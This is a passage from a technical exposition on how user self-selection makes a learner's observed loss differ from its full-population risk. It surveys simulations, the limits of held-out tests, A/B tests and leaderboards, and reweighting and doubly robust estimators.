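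These figures are for the learners that did worst, though, and the simulated favourites came from clusters of similar people. If users' real favourites had less to do with their features, the gaps would probably be smaller. The simulations show that large gaps can arise even when users choose by habit well under half the time, a case that the proof for the two-group market does not cover.

### When better models leave users worse off

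Adding services gives users more chances to find a model that suits them, but it also divides the data among more learners. In Ginart and colleagues' simulations, the accuracy users experienced was often highest at an intermediate number of services. For nearest-neighbour predictors on hand postures, the best number was 16. That simulation had 2,000 users, so each of the 16 predictors got about 125 on average. With more users, the best number would presumably be higher.

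Kwon, Ginart and Zou (2022), in *Competition over data*, tested whether users benefit when services collect data beyond their natural audience. They simulated 18 services and 10,000 users on seven datasets and repeated each setting 30 times. When a service's prediction for a user was uncertain, it could offer that user a discount in return for their data. Users always accepted such an offer, however good or bad the prediction was, and chose at random if several services made one. If no service made an offer, users followed the softmax rule. Each service could buy data from up to 400 users, so purchases could account for up to 7,200 of the 10,000 choices.

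The table gives one example of each of their three measures. Diversity is higher when the services disagree more about the same user.

| Purchases allowed per service | 0 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of all services (hand postures, α = 4) | 40.5% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy of the service each user picks (insurance, α = 2) | 87.5% | 86.7% | 81.4% |
| Diversity of predictions (adult income, α = 4) | 0.371 | 0.270 | 0.187 |

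The first row is one minus the average full-population error, so buying data did what Narang and colleagues want learners to do. Yet the accuracy users experienced fell in most settings. The discounts themselves don't explain the drop, because Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy on new users after the purchases had ended.

The explanation lies in how similar the services became. Let Z be the share of services that are right about a particular user. Under the softmax rule, the chance that this user picks a correct one is

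Ze^α / (Ze^α + 1 − Z).

At α = 4, this chance is 76% even if only one of the 18 services is right, and 98% if half of them are. Suppose each service is right for half the users, but the services make different mistakes, so that every user has nine correct services to choose from. Users then experience 98% accuracy. If the services all improve to 60% accuracy but become identical, users experience 60%, because when one service is wrong for a user, they all are. More generally, Theorem 1 of Kwon and colleagues shows that the services can improve on average while users do worse, if users choose well enough and the purchases make Z vary enough from user to user.

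This is the best evidence for judging services by the loss that users experience, but it depends on users who are very good at choosing. At α = 4, a user is 55 times as likely to choose a given correct service as a given wrong one. At α = 0, the two kinds of accuracy are equal, so users gain whenever the services improve on average. There were also exceptions at low α, with users' accuracy rising slightly on two sets of images at α = 1.

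The result also concerns a market where all 18 services buy data. If only one of them improved its model for everyone, users would still have the other 17 specialists. A single learner can therefore have good reason to lower its full-population risk, even when users would be worse off if every learner did so in the same way.

### Political sorting among language models

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, September 2026) simulates a similar loop for language models, with 5,000 users and four models, each with a position on a left-right scale. In each of 100 steps, users tend to choose a model whose politics are close to theirs, and each model moves a little towards the average feedback of its audience. A weaker force pulls all the models back towards the centre.

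The models started close together and moved apart, generally keeping their initial left-to-right order. In a control condition, users chose as before but the simulation shuffled their feedback among the models, which largely eliminated the divergence. The shuffling removes the link between who chooses a model and what it learns, as the random draws do in Ginart and colleagues' baseline, so that link caused the divergence. Users' tendency to return to the same model made the divergence stronger.

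To set how fast models move, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical language models on artificial feedback based on opinion surveys. One model in each pair got 90% of its feedback from simulated Democrats, and the other got 90% from simulated Republicans. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the paired models gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. Random variation in training may account for some of these differences, but in every run the average difference was in the expected political direction.

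The simulation measures how far apart the models end up. It doesn't measure risk, because it has no correct answers to score a model against, and it doesn't report whether users were better or worse off. It therefore supports the mechanism of specialisation but doesn't estimate the gap. The strength of the effect is also uncertain. The main simulation sets users' sensitivity to politics near the top of the range consistent with the human evidence, and at other plausible settings the initial differences don't grow.

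The human evidence comes from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which political identity predicted which of four AI systems people chose, even when they earned money for accurate answers. Of the participants, 71% returned to a model they had previously preferred, well above the 25% expected from random choice among four systems. This figure is not an estimate of the habit weight τ, because people may return out of habit or because they still think the model is best for them.

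### How exclusive users' choices are

Most of these simulations send each user's data to exactly one service, but exclusive use is uncommon, at least among keen users of chat assistants. In late 2025, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*) surveyed people about the assistants they had used in the past six months. Of 170 active users, 17.6% had used only one and 52.9% had used at least three, with an average of 2.83.

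The sample overstates how common it is in the general population to use more than one assistant. Awan and colleagues recruited through Reddit and professional networks, and about 80% of respondents used an assistant daily or almost daily. The question also covered six months, so someone who tried a second assistant once counts the same as someone who splits each day's work between two.

Using several services doesn't remove the selection problem, because people can choose a service separately for each task. Su and Dean note that all the data could come from one individual who sends different tasks to different services. Dean and colleagues let a group's share at a service represent the time the group spends there. If people send programming questions to one assistant and personal letters to another, each learner gets data from nearly every person but only on some of their tasks. Its full-population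 risk is then an average over all the tasks people might bring, and it can be high even if everybody is a user. If people instead divide similar tasks among services more or less at random, each learner gets a fairly representative sample and the gap should be small. The survey didn't record how people divide individual tasks, so its data are consistent with either case.

Respondents who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor, which may reflect habit. But people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it and so be missing from the comparison, and people who came from elsewhere may have had different needs. The difference is therefore weak evidence that first experience, rather than fit, determines which service people use.

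## What metrics from current users can and cannot show

A learner usually starts estimating its full-population risk from the metrics it already has, and nearly all of them come from people who use its model. These metrics can describe current users accurately, but they can't rule out a large gap between observed loss and full-population risk, because populations with very different risks can produce exactly the same records.

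### Two populations with the same records

In the running example, the model errs on 30% of type B people whether or not they use it. A second population is identical except that the model would err on 50% of the type B people who stayed away. We call these the 30% population and the 50% population.

| | 30% population | 50% population |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 4,200 users | 324 | 324 |
| Errors it would make on the 5,800 who stayed away | 1,636 | 2,716 |
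| Observed error | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Full-population error | 19.6% | 30.4% |

All 4,200 user records are the same in both populations, so any calculation based on them gives the same estimate of full-population error in both. The actual error is 19.6% in one population and 30.4% in the other, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 5.4 percentage points in one of them. Adding more users in the same proportions wouldn't help, because their records would also be the same in both.

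Recording each user's type doesn't help either. In the 50% population, 13% of the type B people the model gets right choose it, compared with 6% of those it gets wrong, so selection depends on outcomes even within type B. These two populations are far from the extremes, since the records are consistent with any full-population error from 3.2% to 61.2%.

### Training loss, held-out data and cross-validation

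Training loss is the average loss on the records the learner used to fit the model. It is often too low even for current users, because a flexible model can memorise individual records. A learner can correct for this by training on part of its logs and measuring the loss on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held out for testing each time, so that every record serves once as test data and the estimate is less noisy.

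Held-out testing and cross-validation both sample the learner's own users, and both estimate observed loss well. With 840 held-out users in the running example, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 points. Cross-validation on all 4,200 users reduces it to roughly 0.8 points. But these margins apply to the observed loss of 7.7%, while the full-population error is 19.6% or 30.4%. In the two-group market, the learner that specialises in group 1 has zero loss on its training data, on its held-out data and in every round of cross-validation, but its full-population risk is 90.

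Holding out the most recent month of logs, instead of a random part, can show that a model is out of date, but the held-out data still covers only people who chose the model that month. A good held-out score also doesn't show that further training is harmless, since in Su and Dean's simulations whole-population accuracy sometimes kept falling as training went on.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a service randomly assigns some of its users to a new model and the others to the existing one. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) describes such tests as assessment on live traffic. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable with each other, though not with the full population, so the test reliably shows which model is better for current users.

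Suppose a new model in the running example cuts the error on type A from 4% to 2% but raises the error on type B from 30% to 35%. Among current users, 86% of whom are type A, the error falls from 7.7% to 6.7%, and with enough users the new model wins the test. Over the whole population, the error rises from 19.6% to 21.8%. A change wins the test whenever type A's error falls by more than a sixth of the rise in type B's error, but it reduces full-population error only if type A's error falls by more than one and a half times that rise.

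The test also compares both models on the users that the existing model attracted, so it cannot show whether the new model would attract type B people who currently stay away.

### Satisfaction and retention

Satisfaction scores come from users who stayed long enough to get a survey and chose to answer it, so they miss anyone who gave up after the first few bad predictions. Retention, the share of users still active after some period, does count the people who left, but it covers only people who tried the model. It also reflects habit as well as quality, because a user who strongly favours one model may stay despite poor predictions. Retention is slow to measure because, as Leest and colleagues point out, a service can confirm that someone has left only after a period of inactivity.

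Departures can make other metrics look better. Suppose the only users who quit are half of the 324 the model gets wrong, and the model doesn't change. Retention is then 96%, which looks healthy, and observed error falls from 7.7% to 4.0%, but full-population error is still 19.6%.

First-time users are more informative about full-population risk than established users, because they haven't yet had a chance to leave over bad predictions. If the error is much higher on first-time users than on established ones, poor predictions may be driving people away, or the model may need some history on a user before it can predict well. Even first-time users can differ from people who never try the service.

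### Results by group

Error rates by group are more informative than any overall average. In the running example, the rates among users are 4% for type A and 30% for type B. A learner that knows 60% of the population is type B can combine these rates into an estimate of 19.6% for the full population. That estimate is exactly right if the error rate is also 30% among the 5,400 type B people who stayed away, but 10.8 points too low if their rate is 50%. Calculating error by group also requires a record of each user's group and at least some users in every group.

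A difference in performance between groups doesn't by itself show that something is wrong with the model. Pfohl and colleagues show that even with representative data, the best possible model usually performs better for some groups than for others, because the groups differ in their features or in how predictable their outcomes are. They suggest comparing a group's average loss with the average loss over everyone, weighted so that the distribution of features matches the group's. If the two losses agree, features explain the difference. On US census data, features explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. The two losses can also agree when a model fits badly, so agreement doesn't show that the model is good.

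A model can also do well on current users in every group and still be wrong for the full population. Suppose the label is yes or no, and in every group, people whose label is yes are half as likely to choose the model as people whose label is no. Among people with a 50% chance of a yes, only a third of those who choose the model have that label. A model trained on the users' data predicts 33% for them. In every group, that prediction matches held-out users but is 17 points too low for the full population. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that when people are selected into the data, group results can be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how that selection happened.

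### Public leaderboards

Unlike the other checks, a public leaderboard draws on people outside the learner's own user base. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes voting on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a prominent leaderboard for language models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The platform picks the models, so visitors can't go straight to the one that suits them best. This removes the kind of selection that drives specialisation in the two-group market.

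People choose whether to visit Arena, what to ask and whether to vote, so its data are still subject to selection. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) note in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* that Arena's users select themselves and may have different tastes from other people. A visitor may also be more likely to vote after seeing an answer they like.

Users disagree about which answers are good, so a different mix of voters could produce a different ranking of models. Fradkin and colleagues estimated people's tastes from about 115,000 votes on English-language prompts. They estimate that the average user slightly prefers an answer with a table to an otherwise identical one without, but 42% of users have the opposite preference. When they compared ten language models, the best model for the average user was not the best for 53% of simulated users. *Robust AI Evaluation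 through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also reports that groups in Arena's data differ substantially over which of two models is better.

Organisers can control the mix of voters by recruiting them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes recruiting and paying 23,404 people in the UK and the US through the research platform Prolific for the HUMAINE leaderboard. The sample covered 22 demographic groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics. Such recruitment can balance the characteristics that organisers record, but the voters still signed up for paid online studies and may differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

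Votes also measure preference, which is only loosely related to error. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model score answers for accuracy. When two answers received different scores, the higher-scoring one won the vote 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Mistakes in the scoring may explain some of the disagreement, but a leaderboard position can't be used as an error rate.

### Why a larger sample does not close the gap

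Meng's identity, which gave the figure of 11 randomly chosen people for the running example, shows what a larger sample can and can't change. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives it in a few steps. Because S is 1 for users and 0 for everyone else, the observed loss is E[Sℓ]/w and the full-population risk is E[ℓ], so

L − R = (E[Sℓ] − w × E[ℓ]) / w.

The top of this fraction is the covariance between S and the loss, which equals their correlation ρ times their standard deviations, σ for the loss and √(w(1 − w)) for S. Dividing by w gives the identity:

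L − R = ρ × √((1 − w)/w) × σ.

This is pure algebra and holds however people choose. In the two versions of the running example it gives:

| | ρ | √((1 − w)/w) | σ | L − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% population | −0.255 | 1.175 | 0.397 | −11.9 points |
| 50% population | −0.420 | 1.175 | 0.460 | −22.7 points |

The learner's records don't show which row applies. Everyone in them has S = 1, and the correlation ρ can't be calculated without variation in S. Meng adds that if the sample did reveal ρ, it would also reveal the estimation error, which is impossible without some knowledge of how people came to be in the sample.

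Adding users reduces the gap if it raises w or weakens ρ. If the user base grows only in step with the population, neither changes and the gap stays the same, but the margin of error shrinks. With 10,000 people in the 30% population, the observed error is about 25 standard errors from the truth, using the standard error of a random sample of the same size. With 10 million people, it is about 800. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer. In one of Meng's examples, data on half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, gives an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 400 would if the correlation is 0.05.

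Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination provide a rare real test, because public health agencies also counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with official US figures:

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate of adults with a first dose, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
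| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

In April 2021, a week of responses to the Facebook survey gave a less accurate estimate than a random sample of 10 people would have. The official figures were also imperfect, but even if they were off by 5%, the two large surveys overestimated by at least 14 and 11 percentage points.

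Weighting didn't remove the error. The Census Bureau weighted its responses by education, race, age and sex, and its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only the age and gender variables from the Facebook survey. Its estimate was then 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Facebook's in the same period. This suggests most of the difference came from recruitment. Ipsos recruits from a random sample of postal addresses and gives internet access to people who lack it, while the Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users.

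The errors in the large surveys grew from a few percentage points in January, so the surveys also overstated how fast vaccination was rising. If the level of a learner's observed loss is wrong, the trend may be wrong too.

Evidence from other countries is similar. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in a survey with a median of 25,000 responses, and 14% in one with 2,700. But small samples can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized US surveys, and two missed the official figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official rate, and that the median error across all 34 was 9.8 points.

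### When the missing data are ratings, not people

Even when everyone uses a model, it may get only part of the data it needs. A film service, for example, gets ratings mostly for films that people chose to watch or that the service recommended. Nickel (2024) proves in *No Free Delivery Service* that such passively collected data can't, in general, validate a model's predictions for every user and every film.

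Picture a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and a rating in every cell, most of which the learner never sees. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The ratings the learner sees are not a random sample of the cells.
- The number of ratings per user and per film follows a power law, so a few have very many and most have few.
- The full table has rank at most k, which means that k underlying factors, such as a taste for comedy, determine every rating.
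- All full tables that fit both the observed ratings and the limit on rank are equally likely.

To determine k factors for a user, the learner needs at least k ratings from that user, of films that each have at least k ratings from users who also meet this requirement. The largest set of users and films that satisfies this is the k-core. If any user or film falls outside it, many different full tables fit the data, and their unseen cells can differ without limit. Nickel proves that any estimate of risk then has zero probability of being within a fixed distance of the true value. Held-out data, cross-validation and estimators that reweight the data don't solve this problem, because they all use the same ratings.

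Under a power law, the share of users who can be in the k-core shrinks quickly as tastes get more complex. With parameters that match Book Crossing, a dataset of book ratings, all users have enough ratings at rank 8, but 59% do at rank 10, 11% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100. Collecting more data the same way mostly adds ratings for users and items that already have many.

The problem is illustrated by Nickel, who fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to the same 100,000 film ratings from MovieLens, almost perfectly each time. For unseen cells, the median difference between two tables' predictions was 23% to 49% of the full range of values, depending on the pair. The problem was also uneven across groups, since at rank 60 validation could work for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers.

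The result depends heavily on the last assumption. No uniform probability distribution exists over an unbounded set of tables, and real ratings have a minimum and a maximum, so the zero probability can't hold for every margin of error. The choice of rank 50 also makes disagreement likely. This MovieLens dataset has about 940 users and 1,700 films, and a rank-50 table of that size has roughly 129,000 free parameters, more than the number of ratings. The result does establish that passive data plus a low-rank assumption is often not enough, but a learner that can justify stronger assumptions, such as that users with the same features rate alike, may still be able to estimate its risk. Nickel also notes that validation remains sound for the distribution the data came from, and possible within cores that have enough ratings.

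### What population features add

Learners can sometimes get features for the whole population without labels, for example from a census or a list of customers who don't use the model. They can then test whether their users are typical. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish user records from an equal number of random population records. If it beats chance on held-out records, the users' features differ from the population's.

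In the running example, the best rule assigns every type A record to the users and every type B record to the population. It is right 73% of the time, which would show that the users are unusual. But its accuracy is the same in the 30% and 50% populations, which contain the same people with the same features and differ only in the labels given those features.

The classifier can also do no better than chance when the gap is huge, as it would for learner 1 in the two-group market. It can beat chance when there is no gap, for example if the learner's users mostly own one brand of phone and the brand is unrelated to how well the model predicts.

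Leest and colleagues draw the same distinction for models that engineers monitor over time. Tests on features can detect a change in the features, but detecting a change in how labels depend on features requires labels. Recorded features can also change for reasons unrelated to the population. In their example of a music service, a faulty join between two database tables fills in users' activity with zeros, which looks the same as users becoming less active.

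The comparison is more useful for checking overlap. If the classifier identifies some population records with near certainty, the learner has few or no users like those people, so its records provide little information about the loss on them.

### Warning signs

Some patterns in local data should still make a learner suspect a large gap:

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
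| Observed loss falls while users leave | The model may be losing the people it serves badly | Whether the model itself also improved |
| First-time users have a much higher loss than established ones | Poor predictions may drive people away | Whether the model just needs more history, and how it would do on people who never try it |
| A group with a high loss is rare among users but common in the population | Full-population risk is probably above observed loss | Whether absent members of the group resemble those in the data |
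| A classifier can tell users from the population | The features differ, and overlap may fail | Whether the difference affects the loss, and whether labels given features differ too |
| The model does much worse on a public leaderboard than among its own users | It may suit its own users better than outsiders | How the voters and their prompts differ from the population |

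## Estimating full-population risk by reweighting recorded features

If selection is on features, a learner can use population features to correct its observed loss by giving more weight to kinds of users who are rarer in its data than in the population. The model stays fixed, because the aim is only to measure its risk.

The estimate requires:

- labelled records of users that the learner kept out of training
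- features, without labels, from a random sample of the population
- covariate shift, so that people with the same features have the same distribution of labels whether or not they use the model
- overlap, so that every kind of person in the population has some chance of appearing among the users.

The population sample has to include users in their natural proportion. If it contains only non-users, weighting towards it estimates U, the average loss on non-users. The learner can then estimate the full-population risk as R = wL + (1 − w)U, where L is its observed loss and w is the share of the population who are users.

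### The importance-weighted estimate

Two lines turn full-population risk into an average over users:

R(θ) = E[ E[ℓ | x, S = 1] ]

R(θ) = E[ r(x) × ℓ | S = 1 ], where r(x) = P(x) / P(x | S = 1)

The first line averages over the population but takes the loss for each kind of person from users with the same features, which covariate shift justifies. The second line averages over users, and the importance weight r(x) corrects for the difference in features between users and the population. Without overlap, computing r(x) would require dividing by zero.

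By Bayes' rule, P(x | S = 1) = P(x) × P(S = 1 | x) / w, so

r(x) = w / P(S = 1 | x).

Each held-out user's weight is the observed share divided by the probability that someone with that user's features chooses the model. The learner estimates full-population risk by multiplying each held-out user's loss by their weight and averaging the results.

Weighting of this kind goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which used it to fit statistical models. In *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, Hou and Xia (2026) credit that paper with showing that this ratio is the best weight in large samples. They add that estimating a model's risk without bias generally requires weighting, even when fitting the model does not.

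In the running example, the weight is 0.42/0.9 = 0.47 for type A and 0.42/0.1 = 4.2 for type B. The 144 errors on type A users count as 67.2, and the 180 errors on type B users count as 756. The total is 823.2 out of 4,200, or 19.6%, which is the true full-population error. The reweighted estimate, like the estimate from group error rates, is too low for the 50% population, where choice depends on outcomes.

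### What unequal weights cost in precision

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a minority of users can account for most of it. The effective sample size measures this cost:

effective sample size = (Σ r)² / Σ r²

where both sums run over the held-out users. If all weights are equal, it is the number of users. A sample of 1,000 users in the running example contains about 857 from type A and 143 from type B, and its effective size is about 369.

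The weighted estimate from those 1,000 users has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 people from the population would have a standard error of 1.3 points, and a random sample of 369, the effective sample size, would have one of 2.1. The effective sample size slightly overstates the precision here because it depends only on the weights, and the users with large weights also have the most variable losses.

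Precision collapses as type B becomes rarer among users. Suppose everything else stays the same but type B people choose the model less often:

| Chance that a type B person chooses the model | Type B among 1,000 users | Weight on each | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 143 | 4.2 | 369 | 2.4 points |
| 5% | 77 | 7.8 | 206 | 3.2 points |
| 1% | 16 | 36.6 | 45 | 7.0 points |

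At 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 users contains fewer than two type B people on average. About 19% of samples contain none, and in those the estimate is type A's error rate of around 4%. If a sample contains exactly one, the estimate is about 49% if the model gets that person wrong and 2% if it gets them right.

Adding more users of the same mix slowly reduces this problem, though it doesn't reduce the gap itself. Reaching an effective sample size of 369 takes about 8,200 users when type B people choose the model 1% of the time, and about 80,000 when they choose it 0.1% of the time.

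### Ways to estimate the weights

A learner can get the weights by counting when there are two types, but with dozens of features most combinations occur once or never, so it needs a model. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* warns that estimating the two feature distributions separately and dividing one by the other tends to work poorly, because estimating a distribution is hard in itself. An error in a small denominator also causes a large error in the weight.

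A classifier trained to tell user records from population records, which the learner may already have built to test whether its users are typical, avoids estimating either distribution. If η(x) is the predicted probability that a record with features x came from the population sample, then

r(x) = (number of user records / number of population records) × η(x) / (1 − η(x)).

With equal numbers of records in the running example, η is 0.318 for type A and 0.808 for type B, which gives weights of 0.47 and 4.2. The method works with any classifier that outputs accurate probabilities. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that classifier-based weights are sensitive to poor calibration and can vary widely when overlap is limited. If type B people choose the model 1% of the time, the correct η for type B is 0.973, which gives a weight of 36.6. A prediction of 0.96 would give 24, and 0.98 would give 49.

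Kernel mean matching looks for weights that make the users' weighted average features equal the population's, without estimating the probabilities. In the running example, the weights would make type B 60% of the weighted users. Matching a few averages doesn't guarantee the correct weights when there are many features. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) explains that kernel mean matching solves this by matching a very large family of averages. The analyst still has to choose the kernel, which determines how similar two records must be to count as alike.

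A further approach fits the ratio r(x) directly, as a weighted sum of simple functions. As *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) describes, KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) brings the reweighted user distribution as close as possible to the population's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. LSIF (least-squares importance fitting) minimises the squared error of the ratio itself. This is possible without knowing the true ratio, because

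½ E[(r̂ − r)² | S = 1] = ½ E[r̂² | S = 1] − E[r̂] + constant.

The learner can compute the first term on the right from its users and the second from the population sample. The constant doesn't depend on r̂. For two types, the minimum is again at 0.47 and 4.2.

The unconstrained version, uLSIF, is faster because it drops the requirement that the coefficients be positive and sets any negative weights to zero afterwards. *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) prefers this family because it needs only a quadratic optimisation and allows cross-validation, so a learner can choose the settings by how well they predict the ratio on held-out records. But *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that KLIEP and LSIF typically use functions chosen in advance, not learned from the data. This can be a serious limitation with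 images or text.

A well-calibrated classifier is a sensible default for a learner with many ordinary features, and uLSIF is a useful check on it. All of these methods become less reliable when the distributions of users and the population differ greatly. The survey by Kimura and Hino describes one remedy, which is to estimate a chain of smaller ratios between intermediate distributions and multiply them together. This can improve the weights, but it cannot provide losses for people who are absent from the data.

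### Normalising and truncating weights

Estimated weights rarely average exactly 1. Normalising corrects for this by dividing the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of users. The observed share then cancels out, so 1/P(S = 1 | x) can be used as the weight when the size of the market is unknown. In the running example, normalising also reduces the standard error from 2.7 to 2.4 points.

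However, the estimate is slightly biased, because the ratio of two noisy averages differs, on average, from the ratio of their true values. For 1,000 users in the running example, the bias is about −0.02 points. It is inversely proportional to the number of users and usually negligible next to the standard error.

Truncating means replacing every weight above a cap with the cap. This prevents a few users from dominating the estimate, but it leaves the kinds of people they represent underweighted, and more data does not remove that bias if the cap stays the same. Take the version of the example in which type B people choose the model 1% of the time, and normalise after truncating:

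| Cap on weights | 5 | 10 | 20 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated error in a large sample | 8.4% | 11.6% | 15.7% | 19.6% |

With 1,000 users, a cap of 5 cuts the standard error from 7.0 to 2.2 points but moves the estimate 11 points from the truth. The usual 95% interval, about 4% to 13%, would look reasonable but exclude the true value. A cap does less harm when the affected users are a small part of the population or have losses similar to everyone else's.

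Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate weights that have no upper limit. They first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the population with a mixture of the population and the users. With a half-and-half mixture, this ratio cannot exceed 2, and a weight of 36.6 corresponds to a relative ratio of 1.95. They then cap the relative ratio and convert it back to an ordinary weight. The cap depends on the sample size and balances the error from capping against the error from estimating the ratio. They prove convergence under conditions on how smooth the relative ratio is and how often very large weights occur.

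### Outcome regression and doubly robust estimates

A learner can also use outcome regression, which predicts the loss for each kind of person instead of weighting users. It fits a regression ĥ(x) to predict the model's loss on its held-out users, then averages the regression's predictions over the population sample. In the running example, this means combining the two types' error rates, 4% and 30%, in their population proportions, which gives 19.6%. Outcome regression doesn't involve large weights, but it has to extrapolate if few users resemble some part of the population.

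A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods:

R̂ = average of ĥ(x) over the population sample + average of r̂(x) × (ℓ − ĥ(x)) over users

The second term uses the regression's errors on actual users to correct its predictions. To see why one of the two models may be wrong, let h(x) be the true average loss for people with features x. In a large sample, the regression's error over the population is the average of ĥ − h, which equals the average of r × (ĥ − h) over users. The correction adds the average of r̂ × (h − ĥ) over users. Together they leave an error of

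E[ (r̂(x) − r(x)) × (h(x) − ĥ(x)) | S = 1 ].

This is zero if either the weights or the regression is right. Suppose the regression wrongly predicts 10% for both types. With the correct weights, the correction is 0.4 × (4 − 10) + 0.6 × (30 − 10) = 9.6 points, which raises the estimate from 10% to 19.6%. If the regression is right but every weight is wrongly set to 1, the regression's errors cancel out within each type and the estimate is still 19.6%. If both mistakes occur, the estimate is 7.7%, no better than the observed error.

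Both models are usually somewhat wrong. If the weight on type B and its predicted error are each 10% too low, weighting alone and regression alone both underestimate the risk by 1.8 points, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.18. This advantage mostly disappears if either error is large. In the 1% version of the example, a cap of 5 keeps the weight on type B far below 36.6. If the regression then predicts 27% instead of 30%, the doubly robust estimate is 1.6 points too low, almost as bad as regression alone.

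In *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) developed this estimator for a fixed prediction model and tested it in simulations with 1,000 records each. They measured loss with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. The uncorrected loss was 12% too low. The doubly robust estimate had no noticeable bias when only one of the two models it relies on was wrong, but all the estimates were biased when both were wrong. With flexible regressions for both models, the doubly robust estimate had a bias of 1.1%.

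They also applied the method to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The labelled data came from a US screening trial whose participants were better educated and less diverse than the people eligible for screening nationally. A national health survey supplied features for 189 eligible people but no later diagnoses.

| Method | Estimated Brier score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
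| Outcome regression | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three were well above the uncorrected figure. Their agreement doesn't confirm that they are right, because no one in the national sample had a recorded outcome. Morrison and colleagues therefore split the trial's participants into an artificial source and target and hid the target's outcomes from the estimators. The corrected estimates came close to the loss calculated from the hidden outcomes. The regression's smaller standard error is not by itself a reason to prefer it, because the standard error doesn't include bias from a badly specified regression.

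### Estimating risk in a new population

A learner may want to know how its model would do in a market it hasn't entered, when even its current market has labels only for people who chose it. Ulichney and Coston study this combination. They call the population that supplied the data the source and the one where the model will be used the target. Let D equal 1 for a person in the source whose label is on record. Their estimand, the quantity they want to know, is the fixed model's average loss in the target:

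ψ = E[ℓ | target].

They make four assumptions:

1. Within the source, whether a label is on record depends only on the features.
2. People with the same features have the same distribution of labels in the source and the target.
3. Everyone in the source has at least some fixed positive chance of having a label on record.
4. No kind of person is more than some fixed number of times as common in the target as in the source.

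Write μ(x) for the average loss among labelled source people with features x, π(x) for the chance that a source person with those features has a label, and p for the distribution of features. The assumptions then imply

ψ = E[μ(x) | target] = E[ (p_target(x) / p_source(x)) × (D / π(x)) × ℓ | source ].

The first expression is outcome regression. The second uses two weights, one to correct for the difference between the populations and one to correct for the missing labels. Suppose the learner in the running example plans to enter a market that is 20% type A and 80% type B. The combined weight is (0.2/0.4)/0.9 = 0.56 for type A and (0.8/0.6)/0.1 = 13.3 for type B. Applying these weights to the 144 and 180 errors gives 2,480 errors per 10,000 people, or 24.8%. If the new market had the same mix as the old one, the second expression would reduce to the ordinary importance-weighted estimate.

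Their estimator is doubly robust. Pool the source and target records, and let g(x) be the chance that a pooled record with features x comes from the target and q(x) the chance that it is a labelled source record. With n target records and hats for estimated quantities,

ψ̂ = (1/n) × [ Σ μ̂(x) over target records + Σ (ĝ(x)/q̂(x)) × (ℓ − μ̂(x)) over labelled source records ].

The remaining bias depends on the error in μ̂ multiplied by the errors in ĝ and q̂, so the learner can use flexible machine-learning models that converge slowly. With 10,000 records, if each model's error is around 0.1, their product is around 0.01, which is the usual scale of sampling error. Ulichney and Coston fit the models on one part of the data and average over another, swapping the parts in turn, to keep the models from fitting noise in the records they evaluate. Statisticians call the combination of multiplied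 errors and data splitting double machine learning.

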